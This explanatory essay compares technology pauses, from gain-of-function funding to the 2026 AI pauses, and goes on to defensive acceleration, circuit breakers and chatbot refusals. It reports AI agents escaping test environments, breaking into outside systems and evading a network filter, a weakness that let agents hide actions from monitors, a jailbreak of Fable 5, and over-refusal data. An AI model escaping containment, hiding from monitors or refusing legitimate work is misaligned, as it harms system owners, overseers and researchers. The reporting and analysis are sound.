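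In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. Neither incident involved gain-of-function research, but they made assurances about laboratory safety harder to believe. That October, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. NIH told about twenty projects to halt. Some were only adapting the MERS virus to mice to test treatments, and NIH soon exempted several.

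NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, once the health department had a procedure for reviewing risky proposals before funding them. The government had taken nearly three years after the ferret experiments to impose the pause, and then took 38 months to decide what should replace it. The pause covered only federal money, so private and foreign laboratories could continue.

It is still unclear whether the pause was right, because nobody knows how likely the halted projects were to cause an outbreak, or what vaccines or warnings they might have produced. People also disagree about what the pause covered. In 2016 NIH ruled that it did not cover bat coronavirus experiments the agency was funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Critics have attacked that ruling since COVID-19 appeared, and whether or not it was correct, NIH was deciding if the pause applied to its own grants.

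US policy on gain-of-function research has kept changing. The 2017 review procedure covered only a handful of projects, and in May 2024 the Biden White House announced a broader policy that would start a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until his officials had written a replacement policy. He gave them 120 days, but the deadline passed that September without a replacement, and the suspension had no end date.

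### Mirror bacteria

The warning about mirror bacteria came much earlier in the technology's development. When 38 scientists published it in *Science* in December 2024, nobody was close to making such an organism, so they were mostly asking colleagues and funders to give up future projects. The request had no legal force, but like the 1974 letter, it was persuasive because some signatories were giving up their own work.

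The boundary of the restraint on mirror life is harder to draw. Berg's letter could name two kinds of experiment and leave the rest alone, but a mirror-image ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins, would help people make both mirror drugs and a mirror cell. So far the restraint has required people to give up little, and nobody has lifted it. If the danger is real, the restraint is a rare example of people acting before there was anything to contain.

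### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Governments can also act within days. On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a few trusted partners. Three days later the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the country. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. DW reported that the order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees.

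Researchers at Amazon raised the alarm after they found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified flaws in software and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and access returned the next day. The Commerce Department lifted them after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a small model that sorts requests into allowed and blocked. It stops the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

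There is a decent case that this was a false suspension. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon tests on weaker models already available, several found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is correct, taking Fable 5 away from everyone removed almost no danger. Anthropic wanted its product back, so it had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others can try to check it.

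Neither side had an agreed standard to appeal to. Anthropic says that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. It has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would need, and how easily people could find the technique. On Anthropic's figures, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. The government gave a vaguer reason for lifting the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. Another developer could not easily tell from that what it would have to do.

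### OpenAI's pauses

The other stops of 2026 were voluntary. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model gets higher scores for some results than for others. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

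OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. On 7 August it had said it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model, and its safety framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. A White House official said the company had told the administration about the delay voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release.

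OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests, designed the remedy and decided when it was sufficient. It wrote many of the new security requirements while the work was already on hold. The pause was still a sacrifice. OpenAI says the work caused "great cost and delays", and its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

The next failure came on 20 September, when a research agent in training got round a network filter and reached a public chatbot. This time OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Chinese news site 千龙网, reports that an automated monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. That was a large improvement on July and within the 30-minute target OpenAI had set in August. But the agent got out only 23 days after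 the large run restarted, so the August repairs had not been enough.

OpenAI gave no end date for the second pause. It would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, and it expected to need more pauses, according to the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

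Outsiders have only partly checked the result. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. On 23 October, three weeks after training resumed, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the two groups had not verified this.

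### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic looked for similar problems of its own only after OpenAI's disclosure in July. It found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside tests. Anthropic later wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company halted outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly halted its internal ones, and paused the riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the time of the post. Some environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, stayed paused until a person could review them or a better classifier was ready.

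An earlier stop at Anthropic is more informative, because nothing had yet gone badly wrong in public. By spring, staff were producing training environments faster than anyone could vet them. In April the company froze all changes to the environments in use for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of them, and each repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could return. The company says the effort was imperfect, partly because human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms. This is direct, if anecdotal, evidence that human review can make automated checks less reliable. But Anthropic does not say how often this happened, and the automated checks also missed some faulty environments.

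In late November the company went further and delayed the start of pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from large amounts of data, from November to January. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would continue if safety progress was inadequate by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called six weeks "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not consider the delay a disaster.

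Competition still seems to have limited how far Anthropic would go. Amodei recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors, but Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. The industry as a whole has not stopped either. OpenAI postponed one version of Astra over safety, then released the next on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

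### How the cases compare

| What people stopped | Who raised the alarm | Who ordered the stop | How long it lasted | Who lifted it | How it looks now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Biologists in the field | The same biologists, by consent | 7 months | The Asilomar meeting | Mostly unnecessary, but cheap |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Scientists, then laboratory accidents | White House | 38 months | NIH | Disputed |
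| Work towards mirror bacteria, 2024 | Biologists, some from the field | Scientists, by consent | Continuing | Nobody | Cheap so far |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Amazon researchers | US government | 18 days | Commerce Department | Probably unnecessary |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | OpenAI, after a break-in | OpenAI | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | OpenAI | Justified, but too little |
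| OpenAI's top models, September 2026 | OpenAI's monitors | OpenAI | 11 days | OpenAI | Justified; repairs partly unverified |
| Anthropic's riskier training, summer 2026 | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic | Several weeks, longer for some | Anthropic | Justified, but late |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run, November 2026 | Anthropic, with no incident | Anthropic | At least 6 weeks | Anthropic is to decide | Too early to tell |

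People noticed danger early when specialists knew about each other's plans, as Pollack knew about Berg's, and late when the danger lay inside systems that nobody was watching closely. The companies that Claude had broken into did not know until Anthropic told them, according to 千龙网. The September escape suggests that automated monitoring can remove much of this delay. In that case the machine only had to raise the alarm, because people made the larger decision to stop training OpenAI's most capable models.

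Decision-makers with a stake in the outcome are harder to avoid, because the people who understand a technology first are usually the ones developing it. Their involvement can help a suspension hold. Berg's colleagues could hardly dismiss him as an ignorant outsider, and scientists appear to have respected the 1974 halt without enforcement. But people agree to a stop most readily when it is short and everyone gives up about the same amount. OpenAI, whose rivals are a few months behind, promises to slow or stop whenever it finds the risk unacceptable, so it would both judge the risk and decide when to restart.

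Most of the stops also began without a rule for ending them. Berg's letter at least called for a meeting, but the White House in 2014 had to create a review system before it could end its pause. For AI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree in advance on a common limit to how capable their models may become, how to measure it, and what they must demonstrate before anyone exceeds it. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), one of his suggested measures is how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He would combine several measures, because developers use different data and later training can make a model more capable without changing that score. Nobody has adopted the plan yet, but it is right to settle how a stop will end before it begins.

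Narrow scope helped too. The 1974 letter did not apply to most of biology, and NIH improved the 2014 pause by exempting projects it should not have covered. The Fable 5 order was worded narrowly but was total in practice, because nobody had checked whether the company could carry it out as written. An AI judge could also fail to check this.

### Missing cases

These cases are famous or recent, so they are a poor sample. Writers remember Asilomar because prominent scientists took part and the story ended well. When a researcher quietly drops an idea, or a funder turns it down, there is usually nothing to study.

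Less celebrated pauses can look much less successful. In 1925 the American makers of leaded petrol suspended sales after workers died of lead poisoning. An expert committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, sales resumed in 1926, and people went on breathing lead for decades. This case weakens the argument for expert review and short voluntary pauses. A full assessment would also include the dangerous technologies that nobody tried to stop.

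It is also very hard to show that a pause prevented a disaster. Suppose the virus projects halted in 2014 had a one in a thousand chance each year of starting a pandemic. A three-year halt would prevent a pandemic about three times in a thousand, and the other 997 times the world would look the same with or without it. If such a pandemic killed ten million people, the halt would save 30,000 lives on average, even though it would nearly always look like a waste of time. An AI judge that ordered the same halt would have as much trouble proving that the decision was right.

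## Could AI speed up protective technologies instead of blocking dangerous ones?

The halts of 2026 were useful mainly because people used the time to repair something. Another plan is to finish the repairs sooner, so that nobody has to stop the dangerous technology. This is the accelerating half of differential technology development, and it uses AI to build protections rather than to decide which technologies to halt.

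The most detailed proposal is Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), in which Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt ask which uses of AI would do most to help humanity avoid existential catastrophe. They favour three groups of tools:

- Epistemic tools help people see what is coming. Examples are forecasting systems, fact-checkers and AI that helps with hard philosophical questions.
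- Coordination tools help rivals reach agreements and keep them. An automated negotiator could explore far more possible deals than diplomats can, and an AI arms inspector could check a weapons site without leaking its other secrets.
- Risk-targeted tools deal with one danger each. They include automated research into AI safety, better computer security, and screening that stops people from ordering the DNA of a dangerous virus.

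The coordination tools are most relevant to Goertzel's argument. He expected that if one power gave up a technology, its rivals would carry on with it, but a state that could verify its rivals' compliance would have less reason to carry on. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn, however, that some of these tools could help a small group take and keep power. They also suggest that sufficiently robust AI systems could enforce parts of a treaty. A system that enforced a treaty on mirror bacteria by blocking DNA orders would hold a veto, although states would at least have agreed on the rule beforehand.

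Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt see several ways to make protective tools arrive earlier. People can collect the data a tool needs and build tests of how well it works, since developers quickly improve what they can measure. They can write scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. They can persuade whoever controls large amounts of computing power to use it for protective research. They can also remove obstacles that have little to do with AI, for example by building a brand that cautious institutions trust. These efforts might save only weeks or months for a product that companies already want to sell. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think the gain could be many months or even years for tools that the market neglects.

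### When a head start is enough

Suppose a dangerous technology is due in year 5 and the defence against it in year 6. People would have no protection for a year. If engineers bring the defence forward by 18 months, it arrives six months before the threat, without a ban. Delaying the threat by 18 months would also put the defence six months ahead, but everyone would wait longer for any benefits of the dangerous technology.

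Nobody knows such dates in advance. Suppose instead that the threat is equally likely to arrive at any time between year 3 and year 7. If the defence arrives in year 6, the threat has a 75 per cent chance of coming first. Bringing the defence forward to year 4.5 halves that chance. It also cuts the average time without protection by more than half, from over 13 months to just over three, because any remaining gap is likely to be shorter. So a head start can be worth paying for even if the defence might still arrive after the threat.

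The calculation changes if the defence takes time to spread, or if the same research also speeds up the threat:

| What happens | Threat arrives | Defence in place | Time without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | Year 5 | Year 6 | 1 year |
| Defence comes 18 months sooner | Year 5 | Year 4.5 | None |
| The same, but adoption takes 2 years | Year 5 | Year 6.5 | 18 months |
| The same research brings the threat forward by 1 year | Year 4 | Year 4.5 | 6 months |
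| The same research brings the threat forward by 18 months | Year 3.5 | Year 4.5 | 1 year |

In the last case, acceleration has achieved nothing except to make the dangerous year start sooner.

Slow adoption weakens any defence that works only when nearly everyone has it. A vaccine does little good until people receive it, and one DNA synthesis company that doesn't screen its orders can supply the customers that all the others reject.

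Research that helps both attackers and defenders is harder to avoid. When an AI system finds a flaw in a bank's software, it has completed the first step towards exploiting the flaw as well as fixing it. In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that some protective tools might make powerful AI arrive sooner, because automating research in one field can help to automate it in another. They would weigh that drawback against the benefit of having the tool early. They are much less worried about negotiation software, since it contributes little to general AI progress.

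Sometimes there is no defence to accelerate. Mirror bacteria may be such a case, and then only delay or abandonment is left.

### Why speeding up is easier than slowing down

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt use the term "differential AI development" for policies that speed up safer kinds of AI or slow down riskier ones. These policies can target applications or paradigms, which are the approaches developers use to build applications. For example, developing a negotiation tool speeds up an application, while taxing an opaque way of building AI agents slows down a paradigm, so that developers prefer agents whose workings people can read.

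They focus on speeding up applications of AI. Changing the paradigm used to build AI could have longer-lasting effects, because later systems build on earlier ones. But competing with the paradigms that rich companies already back could be very expensive, and promoting a new one might speed up AI as a whole.

They prefer acceleration to delay mainly because one party can often speed up a technology alone. If anyone makes a breakthrough, the world has it, whereas a delay fails as soon as one capable group refuses to join. People are also more likely to oppose a delay, since somebody usually loses by it, while hardly anyone objects to a better fact-checker, for example.

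This is a good argument about what is feasible. But people who can accelerate a technology without anyone's consent can also accelerate the wrong one. In the dispute over gain-of-function research, for example, both sides could claim to be protecting people from a pandemic, so somebody still has to judge which technologies are protective.

Effort spent speeding up a protective tool may also be wasted, because companies might soon have built it anyway, or better AI might make it obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that a short-lived advantage can still matter if it comes at a crucial moment. That's true, but somebody has to predict when that moment will come.

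### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a broader version of the idea in a 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism". He called it d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. *Vitalik's new article* (Buterin, 2025) restated the idea just over a year later. Unlike Goertzel, Buterin wants decentralised protection that doesn't require everyone to trust one powerful guardian.

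According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Buterin, Matt Clifford, who helped to lead the first international AI safety summit, called defensive acceleration one of the most important ideas in the world. His company, Entrepreneur First, also set up a start-up programme inspired by Buterin's essay. But Buterin is wary of military technology, even when it looks defensive. His concern is that people may build a weapon because they sympathise with a country under attack, and a year later another army may be using it in a war they never had in mind.

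Besides acceleration, Buterin's 2025 post proposed legal liability for those who develop, deploy and use AI, and a worldwide "soft pause" built into industrial computing hardware. The pause could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025). Buterin favours decentralisation, so his willingness to keep such a drastic measure in reserve suggests he thinks defensive technologies might not develop fast enough.

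### Resilience or restriction?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar policy from different assumptions. They expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and they regard catastrophic loss of control over it as speculative. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend "resilience", or preparing to limit the harm from attacks and accidents, whatever their source. They reject "nonproliferation", or keeping powerful AI in a few hands. They discuss AI mostly as the technology being judged, rather than as a system that judges other technologies.

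They doubt that restrictions would last, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also think relying on restriction leaves a single point of failure. If thieves copied the one model everyone was guarding, a society that had neglected its other defences would be vulnerable.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The same persuasive email to a company's employee might be marketing or the start of a fraud. So they would put most of the protection on the target's side, in email filters, secure browsers and staff training.

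This leads them to criticise, among other practices, letting AI systems make safety decisions on their own because the systems follow a central policy and users might not. Their objection also applies to AI as the judge. To make such decisions well, a system needs private information about the people it judges, but giving it that information and more autonomy also lets it do more harm if it is faulty. The university's review system has this problem. A filter that reads only DNA sequences can do limited damage, but a system that also reads the laboratory's plans and messages to work out what its staff intend can do much more.

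Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that restrictions are unenforceable does not cover every technology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they accept that controls on nuclear weapons worked to some extent, at enormous cost, because bombs need enriched uranium. They think AI has no equivalent bottleneck, so they expect controls to delay it by a few months at most. Building a mirror cell does require unusual materials, which makes a ban on that work more plausible than a ban on a kind of software.

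Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their 2026 essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that AI is abnormal because its dangers can surprise even the people who build it. He thinks this justifies keeping some products off the market. They respond by pointing to automated tools for finding software flaws, which have outperformed unaided humans for years. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a core part of computer defence.

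That history is reassuring about software, where the owner of a program can examine it, repair it and send out a new version. It is much weaker evidence about technologies that favour attack. According to ChainCatcher's summary, Buterin himself counts times when viruses are easier to make than vaccines as dangerous. Being able to recover is little comfort if a pathogen has killed billions. Kapoor and Narayanan would try to catch attackers earlier, by screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. These measures also stop people from doing things, but they act closer to the harm, which may well be a better place to intervene.

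Their argument also has an internal problem, because it implies a period when attackers have the new tools and many hospitals, schools and power companies do not. They expect AI to transform the economy slowly because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. Most defenders are organisations, and they acknowledge that attackers can skip this process. They also concede that the transition won't be smooth by default, and that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires.

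They also acknowledge that some of their measures, such as encouraging openly available models, would be harmful if AI did become superintelligent, because so many people would have it that nobody could contain it. They recommend these measures cautiously and want policymakers to be ready to change course.

### Giving defenders the model first

In 2026 AI developers tried this approach in computer security. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). In June it added about 150 organisations in more than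 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Glasswing sped up defence and delayed a dangerous technology at the same time. Its partners had a head start only because Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, gives approved organisations one of two levels of access. Daybreak Blue covers ordinary defensive work, and Daybreak Red covers riskier tasks such as simulated attacks. The Red models include GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI designed to refuse fewer such requests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Security firms can use the models for clients but cannot pass on their access, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted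 hands* (2026). By September, Daybreak had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. OpenAI then committed $1 billion to subsidised access and support, which it wants defenders to use up within six months, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

The models do find flaws. After a month, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 that they or the model rated serious, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (May 2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, provides some independent evidence. It counted the serious flaws that 21 large software organisations published each month, and June's total was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure from before the Mythos announcement, although part of the rise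 may come from greater interest in looking for flaws.

Repairs have been much slower. Anthropic also scans open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 97, according to figures Coopersmith (2026) relayed to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087, and maintainers had fixed 629. Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers fixed about 23. At that rate, fixing the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years, though some will turn out not to need fixing. Anthropic had not yet reported about 30,000 other possible flaws, mostly because people have to check them first.

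Companies that fix their own code do better. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic product repaired over 2,100 flaws. But some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write the repairs. AI had sped up the search for flaws but not the maintainers' work, so their backlog grew.

Outsiders have criticised the figures. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem". Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of a set of flaws as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. He also found 421 repairs on Anthropic's dashboard but only 202 in its detailed ledger. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, but he drew both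 comparisons from Anthropic's records. In November, Anthropic disclosed in *About this dashboard* (2026) that many reported flaws had been duplicates, and it lowered three of its totals.

None of these numbers measures whether attacks became rarer, which is the programmes' goal. A published repair does not protect anyone who hasn't installed it, and it may help attackers find the flaw in the old version. OpenAI and Anthropic have both started to put more effort into repairs. OpenAI's "Patch the Planet" scheme, for example, had signed up more than 30 open-source projects by June, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*.

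### Who chooses what to accelerate?

In both programmes the developer decides who gets the head start. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. In its September funding, OpenAI favours water companies, electricity networks, local governments and small banks, which have fewer resources of their own. Both choices are sensible, but they protect different people first, and neither company had to ask the public whom to prioritise. The companies also sell these models, so the defenders they subsidise may later become paying customers. Anthropic at first required its partners to keep their findings confidential, and ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reported that the company relaxed this rule a month later. Anthropic has suggested that an independent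 body might eventually be better suited to run the work.

People make these choices now, but an AI system could make them too. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect that as AI takes over more research, the pace of each field will depend more on how much computing power it gets. Suppose a national research agency lets an AI system allocate its computing time, and a team studying mirror-image drugs needs 10,000 hours. At 1,000 hours a month, the team would finish in ten months. But the system rates the work as too close to a mirror cell and allots it 10 hours a month, so the team would need about 83 years.

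The system has not forbidden the work, so the team can look for computing elsewhere, whereas a suspension would apply to the team at any laboratory under the same law. In this respect the system's power is milder than a veto, but how much milder depends on the agency's share of the computing that such teams use. A refusal is a nuisance if the agency provides 5 per cent of that computing, but it probably ends the project if the agency provides 90 per cent.

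This power is also much harder to see than the power to suspend. A suspension produces an order that the team can read, dispute and ask a human body to override. A small allocation looks the same as losing to a better proposal, so the team may never learn that danger was the reason. Even the agency's officials might not notice unless they compared what each field received with what it would have received on scientific merit. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to meet a high standard of justification when they restrict people because of harm that hasn't happened yet. An allocator could impose such restrictions every month without anyone having to justify them.

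An agency that uses such a system should therefore require it to record every cut it makes because of danger and to tell the team affected. If the team can realistically carry on with someone else's computers, the agency has only declined to help. If it can't, the cut is a suspension, and the team should have the same right to challenge it.

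## What stopping power do automated systems already have?

The computing allocator is hypothetical, but automated systems already stop share trading, nuclear reactors, chatbot requests, DNA orders and AI agents at work. Most act within seconds and without first getting human approval, so they hold a small delegated veto. Some use no AI. In others, an AI system decides what to stop, which is sometimes another AI system.

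### Circuit breakers and reactor shutdowns

American stock exchanges halt trading in all shares and share options when prices fall too far in one day. The rule, called a market-wide circuit breaker, is based on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the index drops 7 per cent below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes if it drops 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it drops 20 per cent. The exchanges and FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, write the rule, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government regulator, approves it. Nobody can appeal a halt, and a 15-minute halt would end before anyone could hear the appeal.

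In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the 7 per cent rule halted trading on four days, including 16 March, when it did so one second after the market opened. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that all of the more than 9,000 securities stopped trading in time, and that the halts seemed to calm the market without doing harm. The group's members represented the exchanges and FINRA, with advisers from large trading firms, so the people who wrote the rule were partly evaluating their own work. On all four days, the index fell further after trading resumed, and nobody can know what it would have done without the halts.

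The exchanges took more than twenty years to settle on how far the market must fall before trading halts. They introduced circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index had fallen 22.6 per cent in one day, and set the first halt at a fall of 250 points, which was then 12 per cent. As the market rose, a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the figure to 350 in early 1997, but when the breaker first tripped that October, 350 points was only 4.54 per cent. SEC staff found little evidence to justify the halt. The exchanges then moved the first threshold to 10 per cent, and in May 2010 the market plunged about 9 per cent and rebounded within minutes without triggering a halt. The present threshold of 7 per cent is a compromise between one that was too low and one that was too high. Under a New York Stock Exchange filing with the SEC, the exchanges must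 analyse any new halt and report on it within six months.

Nuclear reactors have a similar stop. Several sensors usually measure each quantity, such as power, coolant pressure or temperature. The protection system typically acts only when at least two readings of the same quantity cross its limit, so one broken sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. In a common type of reactor, the system then cuts the current to the magnets holding up the control rods, and the rods drop into the core within seconds. The plant's owner proposes the limits and the regulator approves them as part of the licence. Operators cannot contest a shutdown while it is happening, but they find the cause afterwards and restart the reactor when it is safe, often within days. American reactors average less than one unplanned shutdown a year each, including both real faults and false alarms.

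Even a shutdown that works perfectly may not prevent an accident. The reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011 stopped automatically when the earthquake struck. Three of them melted down anyway, because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown and the tsunami had knocked out the power for cooling. An order to halt a biology laboratory could also lead to an accident if it stopped the people who keep the containment running.

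People accept these stops mostly because they leave little to argue about. Anyone can check whether the index fell 7 per cent. Traders and operators know the limits beforehand, and a stop does little harm compared with a market collapse or a damaged reactor core. When a limit is wrong, people can often see that from the record and change the number. Much of this is missing for the mirror bacterium; for example, no instrument can measure how dangerous a research plan is.

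### Models that refuse requests

A chatbot's refusal is harder to predict because it depends on what a request means. Developers train the model to decline some requests. Many also run separate classifiers on requests and answers, and may send a blocked request to a weaker model. The developer writes the rules for both the training and the classifiers. Each refusal covers one request, although the same rule may well block the user's next question on the subject.

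The error rate depends heavily on the questions asked. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an Anthropic paper, reports that the company's classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5 per cent of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam-style test, and 26 per cent of those from GPQA, a much harder set of science questions. The same filter could therefore rarely affect a school pupil but often obstruct a chemist. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors for the same level of protection, so the problem should shrink somewhat as the technology improves.

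Models also differ widely in how often they refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 sets of three protein-design tasks, giving each model every task five times. The tasks in each set differed only in the target protein: a harmless human protein, one from a serious pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.6 to 94.9 per cent. The strictest, Kimi K2.6, must have refused at least about 85 per cent of the harmless tasks, because those made up a third of the total.

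Weidener and colleagues measure how well each model distinguishes risky tasks from harmless ones by subtracting its refusal rate on the harmless tasks from its rate on the riskiest. A model that refuses everything therefore scores zero, as does one that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 scored best, at 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower than its predecessors without refusing more of the riskiest tasks, which means it had mostly become stricter about harmless ones. The score still somewhat overstates the judgement of strict models, because the riskiest tasks also had a legitimate research purpose, and a refusal that counts as correct might turn away someone working on an antitoxin.

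At the other extreme, three of the models refused only 1 in 75 attempts on a separate set of requests that any careful model should reject. A determined user who is refused by one company's model can therefore still try another's.

Developers sometimes knowingly accept false refusals. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. AI researchers objected as soon as they learnt of the rerouting, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. In August a retrained classifier reduced biology diversions by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests. The company does not say what share of the old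 or the remaining diversions were mistakes, so the error rate is unknown.

Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. Legitimate research is hard to tell apart from misuse. Anthropic's own example is the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came from research on the toxic components of snake venom. A request to study those components could look like a request to make a poison.

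Security requests present the same trade-off. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that, in coding tests, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1, so its classifiers still block some harmless work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60 per cent fewer false positives in cybersecurity than before. Part of that drop comes from a rule change that lets users look for software flaws, though not write code that exploits them. Permitting more requests can reduce false positives without making the classifier more accurate.

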